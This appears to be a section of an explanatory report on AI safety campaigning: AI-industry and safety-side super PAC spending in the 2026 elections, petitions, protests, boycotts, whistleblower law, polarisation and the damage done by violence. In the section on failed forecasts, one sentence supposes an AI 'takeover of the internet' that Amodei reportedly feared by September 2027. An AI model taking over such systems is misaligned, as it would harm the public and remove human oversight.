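The dispute over state laws moved into the next elections. Leading the Future, the largest political network funded by the AI industry, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both work through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. An individual could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, but the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million.

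The industry raised far more than the safety side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The two totals overlap because Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of the industry, although Anthropic's money supports Public First's side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

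AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, mostly in primaries. Sledge calculated just before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives results for some of the closest races the super PACs entered.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
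|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores (Public First); $8.1 million against him (Leading the Future) | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Florida 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Public First); $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future) | Moskowitz won |
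| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won |

Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost to Lasher even though the safety side outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. The seat still went to someone who favours regulation, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how he used his victory speech to reject both companies' money and promise to regulate them.

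South Carolina is the best case for a backlash, because Andrews turned the spending into an insult, "Data Center Darline". Still, Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, and Republicans lost many seats where AI was barely an issue. The networks' success rates are no better as evidence, because any group can improve its record by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

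*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters cited the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. That seems right, since few Americans had named technology as the country's most important problem.

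Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of public pressure limiting what AI companies can do, but worry about catastrophe had little to do with it. People who oppose a data centre near their home mostly mention the environment and their quality of life. Less computing might slow the AI race, though Newton pointed out that companies can build elsewhere.

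A vote matters most where the result is in doubt. If 350,000 people vote in a House race and a candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere from 47% to 53%, one vote has about a 1-in-21,000 chance of deciding it. If the winner has a 1-in-1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote on the imaginary safety law, voting adds about 1 in 21 million to the law's chance of passing, about half as much as the average hour of campaigning. In a safe seat, one vote has almost no chance of deciding the general election, so it is more useful in the primary.

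### Petitions

In October 2025 Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

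No government adopted the ban, and companies kept building. The institute's March 2023 open letter had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no company paused then either. Signing takes a minute, and a legislator can't tell from a signature whether the signer lives in her district or would change their vote over the issue. The 2025 statement also did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed.

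Petitions are more useful to other campaigners. A Republican who fears looking eccentric can point to Bannon's signature, and a Democrat can point to Rice's. The organisers can also ask signers to do something harder, such as phone a senator. For an ordinary person, the value of signing depends mostly on whether she acts on those later requests.

### Protest and boycotts

PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI systems and holds lawful demonstrations. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. They said the company had broken its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published a proper safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. They may have been more willing to sign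 it than a general demand to stop AI because the complaint was narrow and outsiders could check it.

Three men went on hunger strike in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Outside Google DeepMind's office, Michaël Trazzi fasted for one week and Denys Sheremet for about two. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did too. The strikers drew press coverage, but neither company did what they asked. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace a year later, but only after the Hugging Face break-in, so the strike is unlikely to be the reason.

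Larger movements give better evidence of what protest can do. On 15 April 2009 the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away in some places. Andreas Madestam and colleagues used the rain as a natural experiment. Where the weather was good, rallies were bigger and Republicans gained well over one extra vote per protester in the 2010 elections. The rallies apparently recruited local activists who kept working afterwards. But hundreds of thousands of people took part, whereas AI protests have usually drawn dozens or a few hundred.

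Disruptive protest attracts attention but can reduce support. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, people who read about protesters blocking traffic or damaging property identified with them less and supported their cause less. However, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's main ring road in 2022, people who had heard more about the protest became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Hunger strikers might help more conventional AI campaigners in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

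If 100,000 people boycott an AI company by canceling a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, the company loses $24 million a year, slightly less than Andreessen alone gave Leading the Future. Most of them will probably switch to a rival, which then has more money to spend on the race to build advanced AI. Brayden King, a sociologist who studied American boycotts, found that boycotts work mainly by damaging a company's reputation in the press, and much less through lost sales.

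Early in 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given money to a group supporting Trump. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, which Curi attributed partly to a revolt among OpenAI's staff. A boycott by employees may be more effective than one by subscribers, because employees are much harder to replace.

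### Legal protection for insiders

Employees who want to warn the public have some legal protection, but it has large gaps. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only when they report to the state's attorney general,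 a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company. It may not cover an engineer on a product team, or a safety researcher who talks to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October were in dispute with the company over contact with an outside evaluator.

Other laws protect whistleblowers in particular cases. European Union rules protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. American securities law protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic, who report fraud against shareholders. If a company falsely told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly, an employee could report the false statement even if no law required the test. Anyone thinking of speaking out should see a lawyer before copying a document or contacting a reporter, because the order of these steps can determine whether the law protects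 them.

### Whether taking sides would backfire

Many safety advocates worry that if Democrats adopt their cause, Republicans will turn against it. Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks this fear is overdone for an issue as popular as regulating AI companies. His main example is Trump's retreat on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intensely partisan criticism. Both policies were unpopular, so the criticism hurt him. Lovely adds that many right-wing commentators endorsed Bernie Sanders' opposition to a brand of surveillance camera while saying how much they disliked Sanders. He thinks Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause, and that large partisan audiences are the way to pressure him. He also supports funding right-wing groups that care about AI risk.

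His examples show that partisan attacks can work, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out, and another writer could choose climate change as a counterexample. American voters of both parties once held similar views on it and then moved far apart. Something similar may have begun with AI, because liberals have become much more worried about extinction since 2023 while conservatives have not.

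Lovely's argument is also limited because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with as many as 56. At least four Republicans would then have to support a bill, and more if Trump vetoed it. Leading the Future makes the same point when it urges safety advocates to build a broad coalition. It has an interest in a slow and moderate bill, but it is right about how many votes are needed.

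The dispute is partly about who has to be persuaded. Loud criticism may work on a president who watches his popularity, while a senator from a conservative state needs to be able to support the bill without seeming to join the other party. Such senators might be persuaded, since most Republican voters also think AI is developing too fast. A group can try both public criticism and private persuasion, but attacking Republicans by name will make it harder to get meetings with them. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, has also angered some Democrats, who told it that opposing members of their party could elect Republicans less inclined to regulate.

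### Attacks, failed forecasts and violence

Campaigners can expect opposition from companies with far more money, as Bores found. In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was backing its critics. Answering such a demand can take a small group weeks. Attacks can also lead more people to oppose the attackers. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating because he feared a rich and ruthless group would frighten politicians into silence.

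Advocates can also damage their own credibility by naming a year for a disaster. If September 2027 passes without the takeover of the internet that Amodei feared, his critics will quote him, even if better safeguards prevented it. Campaigners who say that a disaster is possible, and that nobody can yet rule it out, lose less credibility if it doesn't happen.

Violence would do the most damage. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man formerly linked to the protest group Stop AI. The group said it had cut ties with him and remained committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. The suspect had joined PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

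Such acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and history suggests that they also help their opponents. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American voting near the civil rights protests of the 1960s. He found that peaceful protests moved white voters towards the Democrats, who were more sympathetic to the cause, while violent protests moved them towards the Republicans by enough, he estimated, to decide the 1968 presidential election.
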